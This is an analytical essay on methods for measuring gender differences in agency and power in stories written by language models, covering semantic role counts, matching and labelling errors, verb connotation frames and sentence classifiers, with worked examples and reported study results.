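For some verbs, the label depends on whether the participant meant to act. Bonial and colleagues label a bullet that landed at someone's feet as ARG1 but a man who landed as ARG0. A labeller has to guess intention from the surrounding words, and a stereotype could affect that guess, for instance if the program more readily treats "he" than "she" as acting on purpose. Researchers could easily test this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun.

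The edition of PropBank also matters. Older annotation labelled the dog as ARG0 in "John walked his dog", because the dog does the walking, and gave John a rare extra label, ARGA. By the same logic, Maria was the agent in "Paul walked Maria home", and a count of ARG0 and ARG1 left Paul out. The revised entry makes Paul the agent and Maria the patient. The same story can therefore score differently depending on which edition was used to annotate the labeller's training sentences.

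### Being described

Sentences like "She was radiant" are common enough to treat separately. *be-v; 7 Senses*, a list of the meanings of "be", assigns "she is pretty" to the PropBank entry be.01, in which the person described is the ARG1.

In the story "Maria was radiant. She opened the window and waved. She was happy," Maria is the agent of two verbs ("opened" and "waved") and the ARG1 of two (both uses of "was"). Her agentivity is therefore 50%, although she is alone and performs every action. GPT-4's stories about one woman have almost exactly that rate.

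Descriptions lower the score of whichever gender gets more of them. Suppose that men and women each have N counted mentions, A of them as agents, and that women also have x extra descriptions with "was". Then

agency bias = (A / N) / (A / (N + x)) − 1 = x / N

So seven extra descriptions of women for every 100 other mentions would produce an agency bias of 0.07, about the average for the 79 novels that Luo and colleagues scored. Producing the 0.58 found in GPT-4's stories about one character would take 58 extra descriptions per 100.

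This probably didn't happen on that scale with GPT-4. None of the six sample stories that Su and colleagues print has a character as the subject of "was" or "is". GPT-4 tends to put the description first, as in "Fragile and resilient, the woman in the hospital writhed", and adjectives in that position don't add an ARG1 in a count based on verbs. A 30-word story also has little room for "was". Other verbs without a doer, such as "relax" and "fall", could still account for some of women's patient roles.

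The explanation is more plausible for the novels, because it takes few extra descriptions to produce a gap of 7%. Luo and colleagues also measured how closely each novel associates women with words about appearance, such as "complexion" and "dress". If talk about women's looks were driving the agency scores, novels with more of it should have a higher agency bias, but the correlation was only 0.10. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the appearance measure covers far more than sentences with "was", and many sentences with "was" are about moods or jobs.

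Leaving out all forms of "be" solves only part of the problem. A better method is to split the patients into two columns. The first holds people who are ARG1 of a verb that also has an ARG0, or of a passive verb ("Bob was seen"). The second holds everyone else labelled ARG1, including people who fall, die, return or are radiant. Only the first column comes close to the ordinary meaning of "acted upon", though it also includes people whom somebody fears. If a study reports both columns, readers can see whether women's extra patient roles involve anybody doing anything to them.

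The problem could grow with newer labellers. The 2015 manual also covers adjectives, and one of its examples labels the person who is "smarter" as the ARG1 of that adjective. A program trained on such sentences could count "She was radiant" twice, once for "was" and once for "radiant".

### Her hand and his hand

In GPT-4's terrace story, "Her silhouette pirouetted". Did the woman do that? A reader would say yes, but a program needs a rule.

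Luo and colleagues' strict rule classifies a phrase by its last word, so it assigns her no role. It also excludes "the woman in the hospital", which ends in "hospital". Such omissions could be common in stories like these, because every prompt names a place and the model may well repeat it right after "the woman" or "the man".

A looser rule would accept any phrase that contains a gendered word. Here is what the two rules make of GPT-4's story about a woman in a beauty salon:

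| Words in the story | Role of the phrase | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her tense shoulders relaxed" | ARG1 | not counted | patient |
| "She smiled" | ARG0 | agent | agent |
| "reclaiming her lost identity" | ARG1 | not counted | patient |
| Women's agentivity | | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

(The story also has the word "rejuvenated" after "smiled". If the program takes it for a verb, she may get one more patient role under either rule.)

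The loose rule can also raise the score. If the labeller treats the pirouetting silhouette as ARG0, the woman gains an agent role she would otherwise miss. The direction of the effect depends on whether body parts and feelings in the text tend to act or be acted upon. The loose rule is plainly wrong for "reclaiming her lost identity", because the woman does the reclaiming.

But the strict rule has a serious fault too, because it leaves out nearly everything people do to each other's bodies. In "He kissed her cheek" and "She slapped his face", the ARG1 ends in "cheek" or "face", so each sentence has an agent but no patient. If men in a set of stories keep touching women's hair, hands and shoulders, the rule will miss the kind of passivity the researcher is looking for.

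The loose rule can produce a false gap when the word list is uneven, as with Luo and colleagues' list, which has "her" but not "his". In a balanced text where "He took her hand" and "She took his hand" each occur ten times, men would be counted as agents ten times and never as patients, while women would be counted as agents ten times and patients ten times. Men's agentivity would be 100% and women's 50%, and the measurement would have produced the entire 50-point gap.

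Luo and colleagues avoid this by looking at the last word. Su and colleagues did not publish their rule, so it may have the same problem, but there is weak evidence that it doesn't. They used lists containing both "his" and "her" for a separate analysis of training text, and if they used the same lists for the roles, "his hand" and "her hand" would both count. Those lists contain no names, though, so counting a character called John would have needed a further step.

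The most transparent solution is to give body parts and possessions their own column and calculate the gap with and without them. A difference between the two results would show that the model writes about one gender's body more than the other's.

### The "man" in "woman"

Some errors come from ordinary programming mistakes. No published study of agents and patients has been shown to contain the ones below, but they are easy to make and quick to test for.

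The letters "man" occur in "woman", "male" in "female" and "he" in "she", so a program that searches for strings of letters instead of whole words will count some women as men. This would often bring the two scores closer together, but it can also create a gap. In the text "A woman greeted a man. He thanked her.", each character is the agent once and the patient once, so both agent rates are 50%. If the program counts "woman" as male but classifies the pronouns correctly, men are agents in two of three mentions (67%), and the only remaining mention of a woman is "her", a patient (0%). Stories often introduce a character with a noun in subject position, so the misclassified mentions are not a random sample.

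A program that matches only names misses pronouns. In "Maria opened the door. Paul hugged her", it counts Maria as an agent but not as a patient, because "her" isn't a name. This inflates measured agentivity for anyone who appears by name as a subject and by pronoun as an object. If the model names its men but writes "a woman" and "she", the count may include almost no women. Adding a list of pronouns fixes most of this without coreference resolution, since "he" and "she" already show gender.

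Names such as Alex do need coreference, and its errors matter more in short stories. In "Alex rescued Maria, and she wept", a program that links "she" to Alex will classify Alex as a woman, so the rescue counts as a woman's act and no man is counted in the story. In a novel, hundreds of correct links outnumber a few wrong ones, but a 30-word story may have only one link. The high accuracy that Luo and colleagues found for genders in novels therefore doesn't carry over to short stories.

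### When the labeller gets a role wrong

Suppose now that the program finds every person and every gender correctly, but sometimes confuses agents with patients. Let a be the true share of a gender's mentions that are agents, e₁ the share of agents that the program labels as patients, and e₀ the share of patients that it labels as agents. The program still finds a fraction 1 − e₁ of the real agents, and it adds some patients by mistake:

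observed rate = a(1 − e₁) + (1 − a)e₀

We can rearrange this as

observed rate = e₀ + a(1 − e₀ − e₁)

If the error rates are the same for men and women, the e₀ at the front cancels when we subtract one rate from the other, and the observed gap is the true gap times (1 − e₀ − e₁). With both error rates at 5%, a true gap of 30 points is measured as 27. Equal errors make the gap look smaller than it is, so a researcher who still finds a gap can be a little more confident in it.

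Unequal errors are another matter. Suppose that men and women are both agents 80% of the time, and that the program mislabels 5% of patients of either gender as agents. It mislabels 2% of the men's agent mentions as patients, but 10% of the women's:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True agentivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agents labelled correctly | 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.720 |
| Patients labelled as agents | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
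| Observed agentivity | 0.794 | 0.730 |

In text that treats men and women identically, the program reports a gap of 6.4 points and an agency bias of 0.088, which is higher than the average for the 79 novels. A modest difference in error rates is therefore enough to explain all of a small gap.

Labelling errors can't easily explain a large gap. To bring women's observed rate down to 0.51, roughly the level in GPT-4's stories about one character, the labeller would have to mistake about 38% of women's acts, and 2% of men's, for things that happened to them. Such a high error rate for women would be hard to miss. If the GPT-4 gap is an artefact, the broad meaning of ARG1 and the unpublished matching rule are much more likely causes than wrong labels.

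The formula assumes that every mention receives one of the two labels, but the program also misses some people entirely. This distorts the rate less than mislabelling them. If the program misses 10% of the women who are agents and makes no other mistakes, a true rate of 0.80 becomes 0.72/(0.72 + 0.20), or 0.78. Mislabelling the same 10% as patients would give 0.72.

We can't calculate e₀ or e₁ from F1 scores, such as those that Li and colleagues report for news and fiction, because they count wrong roles together with missed phrases and misplaced boundaries. They also combine the results for men and women.

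### Do these programs work better for one gender?

The best-known evidence of a gender difference in such software concerns the writer's gender. For *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck* (2019), Garimella, Banea and colleagues added the writers' genders to a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles that experts had already analysed by hand for grammar. They trained parsers on sentences by women, by men or by both. The parser trained on men's sentences did best on text by men, while the one trained on both did best on text by women. The team concluded that women's sentences were more varied.

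Go and Falenska (2024), in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, repeated the experiment with the same articles and a rebuilt version of the same type of parser, and averaged six runs of each. The scores are the percentage of words for which the parser found the right grammatical link:

| Parser trained on sentences by | Women's sentences, 2019 | Women's sentences, repeat | Men's sentences, 2019 | Men's sentences, repeat |
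|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 83.17 | 85.24 | 81.15 | 83.03 |
| Men | 83.12 | 84.58 | 83.21 | 83.70 |
| Both | 83.46 | 85.11 | 82.53 | 83.73 |

The pattern changed in the repeat. The parser trained on women's sentences did best on women's sentences, and the one trained on both did best on men's, though by a margin too small to be meaningful. The original result didn't appear consistently in German newspaper text or with a second type of parser either. The 2019 paper had reported no significance tests, and several of its differences were well under one point.

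Women's sentences did remain easier to parse in every condition. Go and Falenska traced this to a mistake in preparing the data. The collection has far more sentences by men, so the original team tried to match each woman's sentence with a man's sentence of similar length. When suitable matches ran out, their procedure took the next man's sentence from a wide range of lengths. In the full English collection, men's sentences were on average 0.24 tokens (words and punctuation marks) shorter than women's. After the matching, they were 3.19 tokens longer, and parsers make more mistakes on long sentences.

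This leaves no good evidence that parsers favour authors of one gender. Evidence about authors also wouldn't settle the matter for model stories, where the author is always the same and the question is whether a role labeller favours *characters* of one gender. But the episode is a useful warning that a labeller can have different error rates for men and women without responding to gender, because the sentences about them differ in length or structure. If a model writes simple sentences about Paul and complicated ones about Maria, e₁ will probably be higher for Maria.

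The evidence on characters comes from Xu and Wang, who swapped the genders in their stories. The swap suggested that their parser was slightly more likely to label male words as subjects, and that this accounted for about half of an already tiny gap. A bias of that size would hardly matter beside a gap of 30 points. However, Xu and Wang used a parser, not a role labeller, and Lent and Søgaard's tests of a role labeller didn't compare men's names with women's.

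### Characters called "they"

All the scores so far put people into two groups, and Luo and colleagues' method drops any name that fits neither. In "Sam opened the door. They greeted Maria, and she thanked them", Sam performs two acts and undergoes one, but gets no score. Maria's rate is still correct at 50%. So the method directly excludes nonbinary characters from the results, without changing the gap between men and women.

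The gap does change if the program guesses. If it links "she" to Sam, it will classify Sam as a woman and credit women with opening the door. Plural "they" creates the opposite risk. In "Sam met Maria at the station. They hugged", both people hug, but a program that reads every "they" as singular would count only Sam. After "Sam met Maria at the station", even a human reader can't tell whether "They were late" refers to one person or two.

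Luo and colleagues justify using only two gender categories by saying that, as far as they know, none of their novels has a transgender or nonbinary character or author. Su and colleagues prompt only for men and women, and acknowledge that this leaves other people out. Neither reason would apply to a study of what a current model writes when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

The definition of agentivity doesn't require two groups, so a researcher can calculate a third rate for characters whom the text calls "they" and report it beside the others, with the differences between each pair. The ratio is more awkward because the researcher must choose which group's rate is the denominator. In practice, there may be too few mentions to draw any conclusions unless the prompts ask for nonbinary characters, and the stories with singular "they" will need closer checking by hand than the rest.

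### A check by hand

Before labelling any stories, a researcher can run the whole chain of programs on a few sentences with known answers. These catch the cruder faults:

| Test sentences | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| The woman greeted the man. | The program reports two men |
| He took her hand. She took his hand. | Only one gender has a patient |
| Maria was tired. | Maria appears among the people acted upon |
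| Maria was thanked by Paul. | Maria is the agent |
| Maria opened the door. Paul hugged her. | Maria has no patient role |
| Sam smiled, and they waved. | Sam counts as a man or a woman |

The real stories need a fuller check:

1. Draw about 200 stories at random, spread evenly over the kinds of prompt.
2. Replace every name, gendered noun and pronoun with a code, so that "She rescued Paul" becomes "P1 rescued P2". Readers then can't lean on the stereotype that the study is trying to measure.
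3. Have two people go through each verb independently and record whether each person acts, is acted upon, or is merely described or undergoes something that nobody does. They mark body parts and possessions separately, and settle their disagreements afterwards. They should look for people in the text itself and not in the program's output, or they will never find the ones it missed.
4. Restore the original words and have the readers record each character's gender, with "neither" and "unclear" among the options. Compare this with a list of every phrase that the program matched and the gender it assigned. If "woman" is in the male column, it will be obvious.
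5. For the mentions that both the readers and the program found, count the confusions between agents and patients, for men and women separately. This gives e₀ and e₁ for each gender.
6. Swap the genders in the full set of stories and run the programs again.

The readers should be people, since a language model would first have to pass a check of the same kind.

Step 5 allows a correction as well as a diagnosis. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

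a = (observed rate − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

In the invented example, this correction turns the men's 0.794 into 0.744/0.93 and the women's 0.730 into 0.68/0.85. Both equal 0.80, so the false gap disappears. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Distinguishing an error rate of 2% from one of 10% takes about 200 agent mentions of each gender, from different stories, and distinguishing 2% from 4% takes more than 1,100.

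The swap in step 6, like Xu and Wang's, measures any fixed bonus for male words on a much larger sample than people could read. It has to change "her" to "his" in "her hand" but to "him" in "saw her". It can't detect the problem with ARG1, because "She was radiant" becomes "He was radiant" and the character keeps the extra patient role. Only the human readers in step 3 can show how many of the women the program labels as patients had anything done to them.

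None of this takes much work for stories as short as GPT-4's. Two hundred of them contain at most 6,000 words, which two people can read and mark in a few days.

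## Does the kind of action change the picture?

A count of agents and patients gives begging the same weight as commanding, even if every label is accurate. It can therefore show men and women as equally active in stories where men command and women beg.

To capture the difference, researchers score each verb, usually with connotation frames, which are dictionary entries for what a verb implies about its participants. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues introduced these frames in 2016 to study sentiment. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasettio and colleagues, 2017) added frames for power and agency.

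### Rating two thousand verbs

The power frame compares the power of the two participants. In "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", the man has less power than the tribunal. If the verb is "demanded" instead, he has authority over it. The agency frame describes only the agent. Agency is high if the verb suggests someone decisive who can advance their own story. "Determine" suggests this more than "experience" does, and "wait" has low agency.

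Sap and colleagues had online workers rate about 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency, with three raters per verb. The raters saw placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so a character's gender could not influence them. Their agreement was low, at 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were between a middle rating and a high or low one. Two raters gave the same verb opposite ratings only about one time in twenty.

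The final ratings are lopsided. The agent has more power than the other participant in 72.8% of the verbs, less in 13.5%, and equal power in the rest. For agency, 78.1% of the verbs are rated high and 10.6% low. So by these ratings, a person who does something to someone else usually looks powerful.

The team then applied the ratings to 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters, 34.6% of them women. A parser found the verbs of which each character was the agent in the scene descriptions. For each kind of verb, the team estimated how the odds that a character is a woman change when the character's score rises by one standard deviation, allowing for how much text the character has:

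| Kind of verb | Change in log odds | Odds of being a woman are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| High agency | −0.951 | 0.39 |
| Agent has more power | −0.468 | 0.63 |
| Low agency | +0.277 | 1.32 |
| Agent has less power | not significant | – |

The pattern held when the team allowed for genre and differences between individual films. Because it covers only what characters do, not what others do to them, it shows that the men in these scripts perform more forceful actions, which a count of roles can't measure.

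Scoring power and agency also differs from asking whether women are present. A film passes the Bechdel test if two named women talk to each other about something other than a man. *Cinderella* (1950) and *Frozen* (2013) both pass. But when Sap and colleagues scored the films' plot summaries on Wikipedia, Cinderella and *Frozen*'s Anna had much less power and agency than Anna's sister Elsa.

### From verbs to people

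Antoniak, Field and colleagues (2023), in *RIVETER*, describe a free program that turns verb ratings into scores for people. It works in six steps:

1. Find the people, using a name finder and a list of general words such as pronouns and professions.
2. Resolve coreference.
3. Parse each sentence and extract triples of subject, verb and direct object.
4. Reduce each verb to its dictionary form and look it up.
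5. Give each person the verb's score. For power, the subject gets +1 and the object −1 if the verb favours the agent, and the other way round if it favours the other participant. Both get 0 if they are equal.
6. Average each person's scores.

The program uses grammar instead of role labels. The paper mentions only ordinary subjects and direct objects, so passives such as "Paul was thanked by Maria" could be a problem. A researcher who already has role labels can avoid this by giving the agent's score to ARG0 and the other participant's to ARG1.

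Here is a four-sentence story with verbs whose power ratings appear in these papers:

| Sentence | Agent | Paul's power | Maria's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul beckoned Maria to his table. | Paul | +1 | −1 |
| She thanked him. | Maria | +1 | −1 |
| She amused him for an hour. | Maria | +1 | −1 |
| Then he trapped her in a corner. | Paul | +1 | −1 |
| **Total or average** | **2 each** | **+1** | **−1** |

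Paul and Maria are each the agent twice and the patient twice. Both have an agentivity of 50%, and the agency bias is zero. But their power scores are as far apart as possible, because Paul is rated as having more power both when he acts and when Maria does. "Amuse" also shows why power and agency need separate ratings. The verb has high agency because Maria acts deliberately, but the raters gave more power to the person she amuses.

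To test the program, Antoniak and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write stories about 32 pairs of unequal characters, such as a doctor and a patient or a boss and a subordinate. In the 85 usable stories, the higher-ranked characters had an average power score of 0.265 and the lower-ranked ones 0.036. The difference is in the expected direction, but the test did not compare men with women.

### How much does the weighting add?

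Since most verbs favour the agent, a power score is partly just another count of agents. We can work out how much. Suppose that everyone draws on the same mix of verbs, in the proportions that Sap and colleagues found. An agent then scores 0.728 − 0.135 = 0.593 on average, and the other participant scores −0.593. For someone who is the agent in a share *a* of their scored mentions, the average is

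0.593a − 0.593(1 − a) = 0.593(2a − 1)

and the gap between men and women is

power gap = 1.186 × (male agentivity − female agentivity)

If men and women perform the same kinds of action, but men are agents 60% of the time and women 40%, men's power score will be 0.24 higher. The 0.23 gap between bosses and subordinates in the GPT-3.5 stories could arise the same way, if bosses were agents about 19 percentage points more often. A gap in average power therefore doesn't show that men's actions are more forceful.

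Averaging the scores separately for agents and patients solves this problem. In the story about Paul and Maria, each character is the agent of two verbs. Paul's average +1 and Maria's −1, and this difference does not depend on how often each of them acts. Sap and colleagues' film study came close to this method because it used only verbs of which a character was the agent.

Stuhler repeated his analysis of novels with two measures that weight each verb by an agency score, and reported results highly similar to those from his plain count. We should expect this if his scores are as lopsided as Sap and colleagues' ratings, because most verbs would get the same weight.

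It also fits what he found about particular verbs. Men are far more likely to court, woo or lift women than the reverse, while women are more likely to refuse, accept or cling to men. But characters of both genders perform most of the very common actions, which dominate any average. For example, a man is the agent in only 61% of the 18,518 uses of "explain to" between men and women, even though the action might seem typically male.

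Stuhler also scored how closely each pair of characters kept to the actions typical of their genders. When this score was one standard deviation higher, the man's lead in agency was 5.7 percentage points larger. A plain count of who acts in novels therefore partly reflects the kind of action too.

This supports using the plain count to measure a general trend over thousands of novels, but it is weaker support for using it on a language model's stories. A model that writes thousands of stories from one prompt may reuse a handful of verbs, and if it has women thank and men beckon, the differences between those verbs will not average out.

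### Power in stories by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

*Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) is the best-designed early study of power in model text. Lucy and Bamman took 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary works of fiction. For each character, they picked ten sentences that contained the character's name but no "he" or "she". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continued each sentence five times.

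The model sometimes made the same character a man in one continuation and a woman in another. Lucy and Bamman paired 7,334 such stories, in which the opening was identical and only the character's gender differed. This rules out weaker openings as the sole reason women came out as weaker.

They didn't measure power with connotation frames, however. They collected the adjectives attached to each character and the verbs of which the character was the subject, and compared these with 113 words for strength and dominance and 141 for weakness, fear and submission. The comparison used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which each word occurs. The power of a word x is

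S(x) = cos(x, average strong word − average weak word)

where cos, the cosine, is high when x points from the weak words towards the strong ones.

Male characters scored as more powerful than female ones, including in the paired stories. The gap was about the same size in the original books.

Lucy and Bamman used the verbs from Sap and colleagues to choose story openings in which the character already does something powerful. These openings hardly raised the characters' power in the rest of the story. Characters who were not male still scored below the average for all male characters. Openings with verbs of thinking, such as "interpret", did make characters more intellectual.

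This suggests that one powerful act in the first sentence isn't enough to override the model's tendencies. But the stories could be up to about 1,800 tokens long, so one sentence was a weak intervention. The measure could also exaggerate the gap. Lucy and Bamman trained their word vectors on the same books and stories, and if these often describe women as weak, a neutral verb that mostly has women as its subject may be placed closer to the weak words. A fixed rating for each verb doesn't have this problem.

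Huang and colleagues used a similar method to compare GPT-3.5 with Reddit users who had answered the same prompts. They told the model to write 500 words as a Reddit user who wanted upvotes. A program called COMET then inferred what each sentence implied about the protagonist, and the team scored the inferences for power and other qualities. The scores differ much more between people and the model than between men and women. They are in standard deviations, and zero is the average over all the stories:

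| Quality | Men, human stories | Women, human stories | Men, GPT-3.5 stories | Women, GPT-3.5 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | −0.38 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| In control | −0.47 | −0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Active rather than passive | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.24 | −0.37 |

Women in GPT-3.5's stories are more powerful than men in the Reddit users' stories by 0.62 standard deviations, about four times the gap between men and women within the model's own stories. GPT-3.5's protagonists are also more powerful but less active than the Reddit users' protagonists. Power and activity can therefore move in opposite directions, so researchers can't treat a measure of one as a measure of the other.

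The model's stories also varied less than the human ones. The gap in power between the model's men and women is 0.15, and the standard deviation within each group is about 0.77, so the gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 in the human stories. The difference between men and women in GPT-3.5's stories is therefore clearer than the raw gaps suggest. Huang and colleagues found that their scores for single words matched human ratings of how "in control" a word sounds fairly well (a correlation of 0.76), but they did not test whether their method scored whole stories correctly.

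Both models are obsolete, and no published study seems to have used connotation frames to compare men and women in stories by a model from 2025 or 2026. *Once Upon a Bias*, from November 2026, counts words associated with agency but doesn't use verb frames.

### One score per verb

The simplest objection to connotation frames is that a verb doesn't always imply the same thing. Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Contextual Affective Analysis*, compare "The hero deserves appellation" with "The boy deserves punishment". Raters thought the writer viewed the hero favourably and the boy unfavourably, but a dictionary with one entry for "deserve" treats them alike. When Field and colleagues reanalysed the original sentiment ratings, agreement between raters rose from 0.28 to 0.40 for the agent when they treated each sentence separately. So some of the apparent disagreement came from differences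 in context. They couldn't repeat this for power and agency, because those raters had seen no context.

In one GPT-3.5 story, Paul interviews Emily for a job, is impressed and hires her. Emily's power score is 0.25 and Paul's is 0.07, partly because he "thanked Emily for her time and wished her luck", and the measure assigns more power to the person who is thanked or wished luck. Antoniak and colleagues take the result as a sign that Emily is the more powerful character. But the score may reflect politeness more than power, since interviewers routinely thank candidates they are about to reject, and Paul decides whether Emily gets the job.

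"Hear" raises a similar problem in *Pride and Prejudice*, where it lowers the power score of female pronouns more than any other verb because the ratings give the hearer little power. But Antoniak and colleagues point out that Austen's women can gain power by hearing news or eavesdropping. The program also lists "her eyes" as a character with low power, so body parts are a problem here, as they are in the role counts.

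Missing verbs are another weakness. Field and colleagues collected 27,602 news articles about the #MeToo movement and found that existing dictionaries covered fewer than 30% of the verbs in them. The dictionaries favour common verbs, so they may cover a larger share of the sentences. But if women in a set of stories pirouette and men stride, and only "stride" has a rating, the comparison leaves out the women's actions.

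To deal with both problems, Field and colleagues trained a program to predict a rating for every verb from the sentence around it. They tested it against two people who read 30 of the articles and ranked the people and institutions in them by power. For 49 pairs, they checked whether each method picked the more powerful one:

| Method | Pairs correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratings from the dictionary | 28 of 49 | 57.1% |
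| Whoever the articles mention more often | 29 of 49 | 59.1% |
| Ratings predicted from context | 35 of 49 | 71.4% |

The counts follow from the published percentages. Guessing would get about 24 or 25 right, so the fixed ratings did little better than chance and no better than counting mentions. The test is small and the two readers found the task hard, but this is still a poor result for the version of the method that most researchers would use. The earlier steps are partly responsible, because the software missed many people. In the first ten articles, Field and colleagues found 28 people and institutions with at least three mentions, and the program found four.

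A fixed rating can still be useful for comparing large groups, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. They don't cancel out in the same way if they affect one gender more. For example, if women in a model's text thank people out of politeness and men seldom thank anyone, the error always lowers the women's score.

### Other languages

The power and agency ratings are for English verbs. Researchers have made related dictionaries for German and several other European languages, but most languages have none. For those languages, researchers can translate the text into English first.

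In the largest recent test of this approach, *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) machine-translated articles on 2,542 battles from 20 language editions of Wikipedia and ran Antoniak and colleagues' program on the translations. The Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions portrayed their own side as more powerful than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions portrayed it as less powerful.

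To check the scores, Xia and Gomez-Zara showed native speakers 50 triples of subject, verb and object in each of four languages, with the original sentences. The table gives the share of triples for which the dictionary's rating matched their judgement:

| Language | Power | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| Chinese | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| Japanese | 73.9% | 69.0% |
| English | 68.0% | 64.0% |

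English scores lowest, although it needed no translation for this check. The differences between the languages are not statistically significant, but nothing suggests that translation did much harm. The bigger problem is that the ratings are mediocre in English too. Agreement on power among the English speakers was only 0.17, on the scale where 0 is chance. In Field and colleagues' test set, always guessing the most common power rating was right for 69.66% of verbs, so a match of 68% to 78% may be largely because most verbs favour the agent.

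The war study also shows that a power score depends on events as well as on how a writer describes them. Across the 20 languages, the more often an edition's own side had won, the larger the lead in power the edition tended to give it (a correlation of 0.95). Winners capture and destroy things, and even a neutral account of a victory has to mention those actions. In fiction, the writer also decides who wins, so a gap in power between men and women can come from the plot, the choice of verbs or both. To separate the two, a researcher could give a model a fixed plot, with the genders swapped in half of the prompts, and compare the verbs it chooses.

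Translation creates a risk for studies of gender that didn't arise in the war study. Japanese sentences often leave out the subject, and an English translation usually has to supply one. If the translation program fills in "he" for the person who gives an order and "she" for the person who obeys, it will add a gender gap that the original story didn't have. Native speakers would need to check the gender of each person in the translation as well as the meaning of the verb.

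## Do measures that need no role labels agree?

Role labels and verb ratings both depend on a program that works out who does what to whom. Many studies of gender in model text skip that step. Some score whole sentences or passages for assertive and caring language, and others fix a trait or an action and let the model assign the person's gender. These studies cover far more models than the role counts do, including several from 2026, so they offer some evidence on whether the gap in GPT-4's stories is specific to GPT-4.

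However, a score for assertive language can disagree with a count of roles, as it did for the kidnapped lawyer. Acts of care can also cause this: "Paul was a bold and ambitious lawyer. Maria comforted him after the trial. She thanked him for his courage." Maria is the agent of "comforted" and "thanked", and Paul is the patient of both. If we leave out "was", her agentivity is 100% and his is zero. But a program that sorts sentences into assertive and caring ones would probably call the sentence about Paul assertive and both sentences about Maria caring, which would make Paul the agentic one. Neither result is wrong, because in "She comforted him" the woman brings the event about, and the event is an act of care.

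A measure that ignores roles can also miss a large difference. Dutta, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Societal Inequality from Model Biases*, studied 17,306 Indian divorce proceedings. They used word vectors to measure how closely "husband" and "wife" were associated with ten verbs such as "beat", "torture" and "cheat". The associations were almost equal, because both words occur near these verbs about equally often. When the team used a parser to mark each person as perpetrator or victim and measured again, men were more closely associated with the verbs as perpetrators, and women as victims.

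### Assertive and caring sentences

The Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), by Wan and Chang, scores sentences. It has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. A typical prompt is a request for a reference letter for Keisha, a 40-year-old Black female chef. The biography and letter prompts combine 40 first names (five for each gender in four racial groups) with 12 occupations and five ages. The review prompts combine the same names with 15 university departments.

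To train their classifier, Wan and Chang had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies in both an "agentic" style that stresses achievement and a "communal" style that stresses relationships or service. Two people checked the labels, and Wan and Chang then fine-tuned BERT on most of the 3,724 remaining sentences. Nearly every original sentence appears in both styles, so the classifier had little chance to learn from this data that "he" goes with achievement and "she" with service.

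The classifier labelled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 46.65% for a program that looked for words from agentic and communal lists. But the second figure is weak evidence of how well word lists work, because a program that always answered "communal" would get the same accuracy (174 of the 373 test sentences are communal) and the same F1 scores. The lists probably matched so few words that the program nearly always defaulted to "communal".

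The classifier has no neutral category, so it has to label a sentence like "Maria was born in Leeds" as either agentic or communal.

The table shows differences in the share of agentic sentences, in percentage points. (Wan and Chang's own gaps are twice as large, because they subtract the communal share from the agentic share before comparing groups.) The last column gives the group with the lowest share among the eight combinations of race and gender:

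| Text | Model | Men minus women | White minus Black | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT-3.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 | Black women |
| Biographies | Llama 3 8B | 4.3 | 4.4 | Hispanic women |
| Biographies | Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 3.8 | Hispanic women |
| Professor reviews | GPT-3.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Black women |
| Professor reviews | Llama 3 8B | 5.8 | 9.9 | Black women |
| Professor reviews | Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 6.2 | Hispanic women |
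| Reference letters | GPT-3.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | Black women |
| Reference letters | Llama 3 8B | 4.7 | 6.0 | Black women |
| Reference letters | Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 3.1 | Hispanic women |

Men are ahead in every row. They are also ahead within each racial group, in all 36 comparisons, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the gaps are small. A five-point gap is one sentence in a letter of 20 sentences. The same classifier found a gap of 5.1 points in biographies written by people and 0.9 points in reviews written by students.

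Texts about Black people have a lower agentic share than texts about white people in all nine rows, and in Llama 3's reviews this gap is much larger than the gap between men and women. Texts about Black women have the lowest share in five rows and texts about Hispanic women in the other four, although Wan and Chang emphasise that Black women rank lowest.

They also call Llama 3 the most biased of the three models, but its overall score is the highest mainly because of the reviews. It has the lowest score of the three for biographies, and on gender alone, Mistral is slightly worse on average.

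Adding an instruction to show no bias had erratic effects. In professor reviews, Llama 3's gender gap fell from 5.8 points to 1.5, but Mistral's grew from 4.1 to 7.6, and GPT-3.5's reversed, putting women ahead by 2.6 points. In the published version of the paper, Wan and Chang propose a different remedy, in which the classifier picks out communal passages for rewriting. They found it more reliable than the instruction, but it treats caring language as a problem, even though a letter may describe someone who really is caring.

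LABE's three models are obsolete, but the same classifier has been used on a newer one. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write career plans for students from four short biographies, changing only the name and pronouns. The classifier labelled 61.0% of sentences as agentic in the 400 plans for men and 59.1% in the 400 plans for women. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for this gap of about −0.4 to +4.2 points, so the gap is probably smaller than most of those in LABE.

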